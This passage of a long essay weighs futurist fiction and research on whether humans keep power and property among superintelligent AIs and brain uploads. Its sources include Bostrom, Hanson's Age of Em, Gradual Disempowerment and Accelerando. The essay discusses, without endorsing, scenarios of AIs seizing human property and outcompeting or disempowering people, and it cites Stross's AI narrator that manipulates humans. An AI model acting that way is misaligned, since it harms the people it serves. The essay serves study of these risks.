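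As one commenter recalls it, the novel's answer is that the economy near the Sun changes so fast that a mind which left even briefly would come back hopelessly out of date. Nobody there would pay for a probe to another star, because the economy would have transformed many times before the probe arrived. This is a better argument for separation than any in *Diaspora*, because the stronger minds stay at home out of self-interest.

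The same commenter did not believe it, because investors who care only about the next moment could still value a distant star through a chain of contracts, each drawing its value from another that falls due slightly later. The post's author raised a simpler objection, that some people would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one, much as the Pilgrims left for America. Banks had considered the same danger, and thought that anything so single-minded would not last long against minds with wider interests. That might be true, but the humans would then be relying on those minds to defend them.

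Stross then joined the discussion and said that his book was much less hopeful than the post made it sound. Its narrator is Aineko, a superhuman AI that looks like a robot cat because that makes humans easier to manipulate. The "survivors" in the final chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and in Stross's view minds like ours can't survive the future he described. The post's author replied that they had missed or forgotten this. If Stross's reading is right, separation fails in the story too.

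### Bostrom's selection argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) why kindness and restraint might not last. His argument requires no malice from anyone. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Minds differ in how they spend their resources. Some put everything into growth, while others spend part of their resources on art, friendship, play or the care of weaker beings.
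2. Minds can copy themselves, or build others like themselves, so their traits carry over to the next generation.
3. Nobody limits the copying or the competition for resources.
4. The minds that put more into growth therefore end up with a larger and larger share of everything.
5. In the long run, a trait that people value survives only if it also helps its owner to compete.

Humans enjoy music and conversation because these tastes did not hurt our ancestors' chances of reproducing, and may have helped. They may not be useful in an economy of digital minds. Bostrom describes two ways things could go wrong. In the first, uploads begin to hire specialised software modules for arithmetic, then for language, and then for running their own lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy may be very productive but contain no conscious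 beings. In the second, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work.

An obvious objection is that people today do not behave like this, since they use contraception and spend money on holidays. Bostrom answers that human evolution is slow and has not caught up with modern conditions, while software can copy itself in minutes. He also considers whether display might preserve some pleasures. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and art or wit might prove a mind's quality in the same way. But digital minds may be able to inspect each other directly, in which case they would not need the display.

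Bostrom also distinguishes being outcompeted in relative terms from being outcompeted in absolute terms, and the difference matters a good deal for humans. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on living well and grows by 2 per cent. After a thousand years the first group is about 17,000 times as rich as the second, whose share of the total has fallen to about 0.006 per cent. The second group has lost nearly all its influence but nothing else, since it is 400 million times richer than it was at the start.

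This result holds only while there is more to acquire. Once every planet has an owner, one group can grow only at the expense of another, and the slower group starts to shrink in absolute terms unless something protects what it has. The LessWrong post criticizes *Accelerando* for never dealing with this stage. If all matter is claimed and reproduction has no limit, the post predicts a return to bare subsistence, as in most of human history.

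Bostrom's own remedy is coordination through a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could tax minds that do nothing but grow and subsidise those that live in ways we value, so that living well would also be a good competitive strategy. The argument would then fail at its third step. However, the singleton would have to cover everyone, since a group outside it could outgrow the rest. It would also have to exist before colonists left for other stars too fast to be caught. And a singleton with bad values would be almost impossible to remove, so this remedy risks locking those values in.

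The argument is conditional, and its third step is the most open to doubt. Competition between states, firms and people has never been entirely free, and a settled majority may be able to hold back a few fast growers. Banks's Culture is one example of such a majority, though he does not explain how its Minds stay in agreement for nine thousand years.

### Law and property

Hanson's proposal does not require the stronger minds to be kind or even to share human values. In the blog post *Prefer law to values*, he says that when he asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted them weak, stupid and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but insisted on giving them the right values. Hanson thinks both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

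He asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Most people would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy things they liked, and not fear robbery. Few would pick a country where the inhabitants were sickly, or choose by looking up the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. While robots are about as capable as humans, people should want them as capable and law-abiding partners. Later, when robots are far more capable, humans will be like pensioners choosing where to retire. They will have no useful skills to sell, but the income from their property should buy a comfortable life in such a rich world. The key is for robots to use the same law with humans as they use to keep the peace among themselves.

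In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that humans once had good reason to fear strangers, but have learned over the last few thousand years to live with them through trade, contracts, law and treaties. He argues that robots only need to be enough like us to use the same methods.

Why would robots keep humans inside that law once they could do without them? In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose basic private-law rights for AIs and expect AIs to want human labour, for example to maintain data centres. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi defends a version that would hold even if humans did no work and lived entirely on income from their property. The AIs would still respect human ownership, because taking it away might damage capital markets in general, which the AIs would need themselves.

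This is a better reason than good will, since it gives the AIs something to lose. But the law has sometimes protected some owners well and others hardly at all. Under the English common law of marriage, a husband controlled most of his wife's property until reforms in the late nineteenth century. London's capital markets thrived throughout, because investors knew which people the rule applied to. If AIs can make an equally clear rule that applies only to humans, they can take human property without alarming one another.

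AIs may not need to seize humans' property to get it. If they controlled the government, they could put a heavy tax on all land, whoever owned it. An AI that earns a thousand times as much from an acre as a human does could easily pay, while the human would have to sell. Humans could also lose their property through bad bargains. On Stross's Saturn, the guide for new arrivals explains that signing a financial contract with anyone who runs Economics 2.0 is legal but stupid, and compares it to giving your bank details to an email fraudster.

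*Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that ordinary investors do well out of shares because businesses tend to gain value, investors have enough information to choose among them, and courts step in if someone steals their stake. In a world of superintelligences, businesses might still gain value, but a human might no longer have enough information to choose among them or courts to protect their stake.

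Hanson's critics raised some of this at the time. One commenter objected that fair markets have existed only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so the shared law would need effective ways to stop any one power from taking control. Another commenter, responding to *On owning galaxies*, defended lasting property rights only as one possible scenario among many, and wrote that nobody will get anything if the AIs turn out to have goals opposed to ours. That seems about right. Hanson and Assadi give real arguments for their mechanism, which is more than most of the fiction does, but it requires AIs that already have a reason to obey the law and can't easily rewrite it.

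### When institutions stop needing people

The law itself is a human institution, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence the three institutions the paper covers, the economy, culture and the state, through deliberate acts such as voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

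In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people no longer get that money through wages, and companies have less reason to make what they want. This could happen without any company intending it, because a firm that insists on human staff and oversight would lose business to one that does not.

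Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states" as evidence of what happens when this dependence weakens. These countries live on income such as oil revenue, so their rulers can pay off the elites and the army and are less answerable to everyone else. AI companies could give a government the same kind of income. AI could also staff the police and the army, which would remove another check on rulers, since human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, but it could keep spreading if AIs carried it.

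People might try to use one institution to repair another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The paper argues that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for their living and have less power to make it keep paying.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, or get richer, but no longer decide where civilisation goes. In "absolute disempowerment", they cannot afford land, energy or food because AIs outbid them. The humans of the Culture are relatively disempowered. They have everything they could ask for, but Minds make nearly all the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would count even this as an enormous loss. The kindness of the Minds, which Banks mostly assumed, keeps it from becoming absolute disempowerment.

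One reply is that the argument leaves out the owners of AI companies. If humans still hold the shares, they receive the profits and can spend them on whatever they like. The likely danger would then be a small group of very powerful people, rather than AI displacing humans as a whole. Against this reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital does not guarantee power in a period of fast growth. But the aristocrats lost to other humans and did not starve, so their example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

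Another reply is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that might slow the slide. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers can bring down a sound bank by believing it will fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička also borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

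The future histories cover human resistance better than the policy paper does. In Mooneyham's timeline, the question of which minds have rights splits alliances and leads to a war, and in Orion's Arm people riot, ban things and emigrate. These details are invented, but a story with human characters has to show what they do when they start to lose, while the paper can leave it out. Resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though, because it may come too late, after the police and the army no longer need people, or lead to a war that the humans lose.

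Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could act. They suggest measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting what AIs may own or decide, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Most of these measures face the same difficulty as Bostrom's singleton, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI to keep its citizens in charge will fall behind one that does not. The limits therefore need international agreement. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

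### Joining the stronger minds

Humans could avoid all these dangers, in a sense, by becoming the stronger minds. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, imagines this in a short story from January 2025, the month in which *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Ngo, in *The Gentle Romance*, follows a lonely programmer through a series of small changes:

- He turns on the AI assistant in his augmented-reality glasses, and learns to read its messages as coloured shapes, which is faster than reading text.
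- He starts to use a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. He calls it his meta-self, and it begins to attend meetings for him.
- Brain scanners replace the predictions with his own thoughts, and later he runs copies of parts of his mind on distant computers.
- A surgical implant lets him remember what the copies did, so he can live several streams of experience at once.
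- His biological brain becomes the slowest part of him. He and his wife, Elena, let their bodies die and live on as software.
- The two of them merge into one person, and that person eventually joins a "hivemind" with friends.

He never has to choose between staying human and becoming something else. Each step is small, he thinks about the important ones for a long time, and each leaves him happier and better at loving people. Early on, the assistant promises that his future self will look back and love him as he is now. In the last scene, the hivemind cannot agree on whether to go to the stars, so it separates for a time to let each member decide alone. He finds that the promise has come true.

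The mechanism depends on each step preserving the person and what he cares about. The story gives some reasons to believe that each step does. His memories carry over, the software makes him check every edit to his mind several times, and at the end he can still stand apart from the hivemind and decide for himself. But the person who judges the process is the one it produced. A process that slowly replaced his values could also end with a being that was pleased with the result and felt tender towards the man it came from.

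Bostrom's first bad outcome starts in the same way, with uploads handing over one mental task after another because an outside service does it better, but they end up with no consciousness. Ngo's programmer is luckier because the services he uses really are trying to help him, and he is under little pressure to change faster than he wants to. Even after AIs write better code than he does, he keeps his job by talking to users about their problems, although the AIs in the story understand people extremely well. If an employer could replace him with an AI, or with a colleague who had given up more of himself, he would have less time to think about each step. Ngo shows what a good merger might feel like, which the arguments about property and selection can't do, but he assumes the conditions that make it safe.

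Not everyone in the story merges. Billions of people keep their bodies, or upload and remain individuals, while millions of hiveminds grow up around them in the solar system. More of these people join the hiveminds over the years, but Ngo does not explain what protects those who never do. Since merging cannot protect them, they still need the hiveminds to be kind, to respect their property, or to want nothing they have.

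## Can a society of uploads be worked out instead of made up?

Ngo, Egan and Stross chose how their uploads would live, while Robin Hanson has tried to deduce it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they could build an AI of human ability, and answered mostly with ordinary economics. In 2016 he expanded the essay into *The Age of Em*, which describes such a world in detail, including the pipes that cool its buildings and how its inhabitants swear. The book is the fullest attempt so far to derive a society of uploads from standard social science.

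Hanson does not claim much certainty. He expects the analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent whether they hold or not. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes this estimate in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016).

### The assumptions

The argument starts from five assumptions:

- An em thinks and behaves like the person whose brain it copies.
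- Ems are cheap to make, and a computer can copy them exactly and run them at different speeds.
- Nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, so engineers can make only small changes to an em's mind.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.
- Markets are competitive, and governments regulate them lightly.

The first and third assumptions let Hanson apply research on humans to ems. The fourth leaves work for ems to do, because cheap AI of human ability would otherwise take their jobs. Hanson chose some of the others, such as light regulation, partly because they make the scenario easier to analyse. He leaves aside whether ems are conscious and says little about what anyone would owe them. His economic argument only requires that they act like the people they were copied from.

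### Why wages fall to the cost of a computer

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to do without her house, her savings and her husband, but it would already know contract law and could start work that day. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

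As an invented example, suppose 1,000 upload lawyers each earn 100,000 a year, and the computer and electricity for each cost 10,000. A new copy brings in 90,000 more than it costs, so whoever decides whether to make one has a strong reason to do so, whether that is the lawyer, a lender or a company that owns her. Each copy also adds to the supply of lawyers, which lowers the price of legal work. Suppose that pay halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

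| Number of lawyers | Pay of each | Pay minus running cost | Total pay of all lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 100 million |
| 4,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 200 million |
| 16,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 400 million |
| 64,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 800 million |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 billion |

Copying is still profitable when wages have dropped to 12,500. It stops at about 100,000 lawyers, when the wage has fallen to the 10,000 it costs to run a copy. Each lawyer then earns a tenth of the old wage, although the total earnings of all lawyers have grown tenfold. A human lawyer cannot pay for food and rent on 10,000 and leaves the profession.

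Even if most uploads hated this and refused to make copies, the result would not change much, because copies of a single willing lawyer could fill the whole market. If she insisted on at least 40,000, wages would stop falling there only until somebody equally good accepted less. Lenders would look for people who accept less, since they are the most likely to repay. Hanson therefore expects the values of uploads to change quickly. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves become a small minority, and those who copy themselves recklessly run out of money. Bostrom described a similar selection process ten years later.

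Hanson calls these wages "Malthusian". In a passage from the book on the economics site Econlib, he cites Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Human wages have avoided this for the past two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, but a factory could make hardware for new ems as fast as it could make anything else.

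The passage also states two conditions: enough ems must be willing to fill new jobs with copies, and they must not organise to avoid competing. Hanson thinks a small number of willing people would be enough. By the time technicians have scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the invented example, that allows pay of up to 40,000. A review of *The Age of Em* on the Bayesian Investor blog raises the question of where in such a range wages would settle, since an em paid 50 per cent above subsistence, the figure Hanson hints at, lives very differently from one paid 1 per cent above it.

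The second condition could fail if governments limited copying. But a limit in one country would move the work to another, so it would have to be global. Officials would also need intrusive surveillance to find hidden copies. Hanson thinks this is possible but hard.

### Speed, growth and the humans who own shares

Most of Hanson's other results depend on cheap copying and on minds running faster on faster computers. He assumes a typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a minute of thought costs about the same at any speed. Managers and programmers tend to run fast.

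Fast ems find the physical world large and slow. A one-hour flight would feel like more than forty days to an em at the typical speed. Two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that far and back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, and a longer delay would disrupt conversation. Hanson therefore puts most ems in a few hot, very dense cities. An em that needs a physical body would have one about a millimetre tall, since small limbs can move quickly enough to keep up with a fast mind.

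Ems work about twelve hours of each day as they experience it. "Spurs" do much of this work. They are copies made at the start of the working day, and they end or retire when it is over. Alexander gives the example of an em surgeon who sleeps well for one night. The hospital copies the rested surgeon, lets the copy operate until it is tired, deletes it, and starts again from the rested version, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as something like drinking too much at a party and forgetting it, because ems who saw it as death would lose work to those who did not.

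Employers would copy only the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each containing all the copies of one original human. Clan members trust each other more than family members do today, and they borrow money, negotiate and take part in politics together. Most working ems are mentally fifty or older, near the peak of their productivity. After a few subjective centuries their minds become too inflexible to compete, and they retire. Retirement can be very cheap because retired ems can run slowly. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at human speed has saved only $10. At 1 per cent interest, its savings earn 10 cents a year, enough to run it indefinitely at a thousandth of human speed, though it then experiences only about one week every twenty years.

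Hanson expects the population of ems to reach the trillions and the economy to double in about a month, compared with about fifteen years for today's world economy. At that rate, the em economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. His first reason for expecting such fast growth is that today's factories take roughly one to three months to make machines worth as much as those they contain, and in an em economy they could produce workers just as fast. His second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

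Humans in this world cannot earn wages, so they live on their property. Hanson hopes that laws shared with ems will protect it. As a group, humans become rich because they owned everything at the start. Shares worth 100,000 that grew as fast as the economy would be worth 6.4 million after six months. The human share of total wealth still falls, and a person with no property gets nothing from this growth. In 1994 Hanson suggested taxing uploads and copies to pay the people who lose out, and admitted that governments often fail to make such deals even when everyone could gain. He also advised readers to spread their savings across many kinds of asset.

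In Hanson's scenario, the era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, which an em at the typical speed experiences as one or two thousand years. He thinks something new will then replace it, but he does not try to say what.

### Would the best workers still behave like people?

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, reviewed the book for Econlib (2016). He accepted cheap ems for the sake of argument but objected to Hanson's deductions about them. Hanson infers how ems would live by analogy with humans, but he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why they would not choose the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In that case, research on ordinary people would be a poor guide to ems, and most of the book's detail about friendship, religion and love would be wrong.

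Alexander reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expected employers to alter ems' minds as well as choose among them. A program could give an em the focus that a stimulant drug provides, without the side effects, or let an employer control the part of its brain that produces pleasure. Alexander thought such workers would be human only in outline. They would belong to an economy of machines making things for other machines, which no longer served any human purpose.

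Hanson answered both critics on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argued that much human behaviour that looks wasteful is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and office friendships help people cooperate. He added that Alexander, who had a full-time job and still wrote long essays, was the sort of person an em economy would copy. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he compared ems to the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not especially submissive. He used the same comparison to answer Caplan's suggestion that owners would drive ems with threats of pain. Research on motivation finds such threats useful only for routine physical work.

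This is decent evidence about the first ems, since they would be nearly unchanged copies of successful people, but much weaker evidence about later ones. One reader of the blog pointed out that an em which did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over an industry, so researchers would earn a lot by finding such changes. The competition that drives wages down to cost would also reward anyone who removed an expensive human trait. Hanson counters that brains are too complex for anyone to remove much, but nobody knows whether that is true.

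Caplan also checked five random pages of the book. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan picked out 23 claims and judged the book 80 per cent wrong. Hanson set aside four claims that he thought Caplan had misread, could not judge or disputed only over a word. Of the remaining 19, Caplan rejected 12, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 concerned the docility of ems, and without that disagreement Hanson put the figure at 31 per cent. Both men are economists and started from the same technology, but much of their disagreement was over which kind of person works best, a question of psychology that standard economics does not answer.

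### How fast, and how safe for humans?

Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that real growth runs into planning rules, shortages of materials and jobs that only slow biological humans can do, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present annual growth rate. Hanson replied that people could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and then to industry. He said such obstacles might delay the start, but a country that removed them would quickly overtake the rest. The earlier jumps show that growth can speed up enormously, but two cases give little support to a figure of one month.

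The wage result would still hold in a weaker form if growth were slower. If factories could not build computers quickly enough, ems would bid up the rent on the existing ones. Wages would still be close to the cost of running an em, but that cost might be 60,000 instead of 10,000. Many humans could then keep their jobs for years.

Caplan also argued that the speed of Hanson's ems undermines his hopes for humans. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. About a hundred generations of fast ems could pass in one human year, and the chance that all of them leave humans alone is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. Humans would therefore face a risk of around 40 per cent a year. The calculation gives every generation the same independent risk, but a stable legal system might become safer with age. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic.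 He said that he had offered "a reasonable hope" for humans, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era.

### Would uploads come first?

Alexander's most damaging objection was that AI would probably arrive before ems. In surveys, AI researchers put human-level AI less than fifty years away. Hanson preferred the answers he got when he informally asked experienced researchers how far their own field had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, and at 5 per cent every twenty years, reaching it would take four centuries. He thought ems could plausibly arrive in a century or so. Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside large surveys about AI while relying on a few enthusiastic futurists about brain scanning. He also observed that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biological version.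 The Wright brothers built a plane without copying a bird's muscles, and people may be able to build a mind without copying a brain.

Hanson replied that he claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems came next, and less on how likely that was. This is reasonable for a conditional argument, but a reader who wants to know about the actual future still has to judge how likely cheap ems are to come next.

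AI has since advanced much faster than Hanson's informal survey suggested. General-purpose models now write large programs, prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and finish long tasks with little supervision. Their abilities are uneven, and people still do many things better, but it is no longer plausible that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first human em appears.

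Brain emulation has also advanced, from a much earlier stage. Hanson says ems need three technologies: fast enough computers, detailed scans and good models of each type of brain cell. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed all three in 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world worked directly on brain emulation.

Computers are the closest to being ready. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified cells. The main difficulties are now memory and the connections between chips. One leading chip could do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain but had less than a third of the memory required.

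Scanning is much further behind. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for young zebrafish, largely because AI does more of the tracing. At $100 each, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so identified cells. Storing a scan of a whole human brain would take more than two billion terabytes.

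Cell models may be the hardest part. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly each one responds, and nobody can yet reliably work out the responses from the wiring, so researchers also have to record living brains. They have recorded about half the neurons of a tiny worm at once, and about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. In mice they can record about a million neurons, some 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make full recordings of mammal brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn the rules in small animals first and then apply them to larger ones. Models built from the fruit fly's wiring have had some success in predicting how its circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

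In Hanson's scheme, it matters which technology comes last. If computers came last, everyone could see ems coming, because the price of computing falls fairly steadily. If cell models came last, a single discovery could make ems possible with little warning, because the scanners and computers would already exist. The 2025 evidence points towards the second case. It also suggests that AI will help create ems, since AI already traces most of the wiring. Ems would then enter an economy that AI had already changed.

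But Hanson's wage argument applies to any workers that are cheap to copy, good enough to replace people, and in competition with one another, whether or not they come from brain scans. Trained AIs are very easy to copy, and copying them does not require their consent. Where an AI can do a whole job, pay for that job should fall towards the cost of running the AI, as it does for the lawyers in the table. Hanson's conclusions about clans, marriage, retirement and attitudes to death do not carry over to AIs in the same way, because he derived them from research on humans.

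### What experts expect of digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people about the same question of order. The participants, who answered in February and March 2025, included AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. Caviola and Saad used "digital mind" more narrowly than usual, to mean a computer system that can have subjective experiences. They also asked participants to count only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly a being's life can go.

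The median participant gave a 20 per cent chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience at all, giving them a median chance of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for systems based on machine learning. But they thought the first digital mind was more likely to come from machine learning, with a median chance of 50 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a brain simulation, 10 per cent for something else and 20 per cent for no digital mind ever. Several explained that money was going into machine learning, while large brain projects had failed to meet their goals.

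Many also expected growth as fast as Hanson predicts. Caviola and Saad told them to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040. Their median answer was that all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. Participants reasoned, like Hanson, that a company able to train one such mind would have enough computers to run many copies. But they disagreed widely. The mean time to reach a trillion, excluding those who answered "never", was almost 500 years because a few people expected very slow growth.

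These numbers deserve caution. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through groups that already study digital minds or AI safety, and they warn that people who find the subject important are probably overrepresented. Nobody has a track record of correct forecasts about machine consciousness, so it is also hard to know whose judgement to trust.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) avoids the question of consciousness by counting systems with five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. Each trait scores 1, 2 or 3. Shiller squares the total, on the view that the traits matter more in combination, and divides by 225, the highest possible result. A future "virtual friend" that scores 2 on acting in its environment and 3 on everything else has a total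 of 14 and a "mindedness" of 196/225, or 0.87. The formula is a convention that no measurement has confirmed.

Shiller then estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. First, he goes through possible uses, such as friends, therapists, robots and office workers, and guesses how many people would adopt each. Second, he starts from the likely supply of computer chips and guesses what share would run digital minds. Using both methods, he estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several powers of ten. He counts roles rather than machines, so one model that acts as a different friend to each of a hundred users counts as a hundred minds.

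Hanson's ems are nearly all workers, and their number grows until making another copy is no longer profitable. Shiller expects computing power to be plentiful and human demand to limit the number of digital minds. In the median case, most are companions, personal assistants and game characters. Workers count for much more in the average, because a few unlikely futures contain enormous numbers of them. Shiller mentions *The Age of Em* as one possible future, in which person-like AIs do the work, and contrasts it with one in which specialised tools do most of the work and show little sign of personality. Caviola and Saad's participants disagree with Shiller about companions, with a median estimate that only 10 per cent of digital minds would be designed for social interaction with humans.

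### Trying out imagined technologies on real people

Hanson had to rely on behavioural evidence from people who have never met an em. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon proposed a more direct method. Researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, for instance in a game or in virtual reality, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the technology rather than from the kind of people in each group.

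All three had worked on an earlier experiment of this general kind, the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. In the game, it was certain who would live and who would die under each choice, but no real car can predict this with certainty.

That gap illustrates the main weakness of the method. People may act differently in a game than they would in life, and the real technology may turn out unlike the imagined one. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon suggest making simulations more immersive and limiting which technologies are studied. AI that would change a whole civilisation is especially hard to study this way. An experiment can add one new device to a participant's world, but the participant still has a present-day job, education and values. Such AI would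 change those too, and therefore the reactions the experiment is meant to measure.

Researchers might still be able to test parts of Hanson's scenario. They could give volunteers a convincing simulation of being copied, vary the pay and the length of the copy's life, and record who accepts the offer. They would learn little about em wages from the average answer, because those wages depend on the few most willing people among those who are good at the job. Finding those few would require a very large sample, and researchers could not observe how the volunteers' copies would feel about the bargain after a thousand years of work.

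## What can be known about the next ten thousand years?

Hanson's account of the em economy covers only a year or two of calendar time, while Mooneyham and the contributors to Orion's Arm continue for centuries or millennia. Some facts about that period are already fairly certain. Plutonium-239, which is common in waste from nuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 75 per cent of what people bury today will remain in 10,000 years. There is no similar way to calculate who will live above it or whether they will know what it is.

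### Limits set by physics

Nothing travels faster than light, so nothing that leaves the Earth today can be more than 10,000 light-years away in 10,000 years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, and its centre is about 26,000 light-years from the Sun. A history that ends 10,000 years from now therefore cannot put humans, uploads or their machines there, however intelligent they become. The ground rules of Orion's Arm include the light-speed limit. If its first colony ships left in the seventh century of its calendar, the farthest settlers in the year 10,600 could be at most about 10,000 light-years away. They would be much nearer than that, because ships take time to speed up and slow down, and colonists stop to build.

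The wormholes in Orion's Arm do not remove the light-speed limit, because somebody has to carry one end of a wormhole to its destination slower than light before it can link two stars. Wormholes are also the least plausible part of the setting's physics, since holding one open would take negative energy in amounts that nobody knows how to produce.

Mooneyham's timeline allows a more exact check. By 2851 the settled region is a sphere with an average radius of 35 light-years, but the outline doesn't say when the expansion began. If the first ships left around 2150, the frontier moved 35 light-years in about 700 years, or at 5 per cent of the speed of light. The region also has a tail about 50 light-years long, which ends 85 light-years from the centre. Ships that left around 2150 would have had to average about 12 per cent of light speed to reach the end of the tail by 2851.

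The ships must go faster if colonists stop on the way. Suppose they cross the 35 light-years in seven equal hops and spend 50 years at each of the six stops building the next ship. That leaves 400 years for travel, so the ships must average nearly 9 per cent of light speed.

Physics allows these speeds, but reaching them takes a great deal of energy. The Voyager 1 probe is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, or 0.006 per cent of light speed. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at 5 per cent of light speed has about 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, almost a fifth of the energy the world now uses in a year. At 12 per cent it has about a full year's worth. The crew would also need a way to stop. Mooneyham's map is therefore possible only for a civilisation with far more energy than ours.

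Energy also limits growth, and a timeline in which energy use grows steadily at anything like a modern rate for 10,000 years is impossible. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If that figure rose by 1 per cent a year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun in about 3,100 years and exceed the output of all the stars in the observable universe after 10,000 years. Settling other stars would help only for a while, because even if settlers spread at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time. That volume would be growing by 1 per cent a year after 300 years, and by only 0.03 per cent a year after 10,000 years. Economic growth could outlast growth in energy use if people learn to get more value from each joule.

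These limits apply to superintelligences too. If the parts of an archailect's star-powered brain were spread across the width of the Earth's orbit, a signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross the brain. Each part might think very quickly, but a thought that involved the whole brain would take at least that long.

### Which trajectories can last

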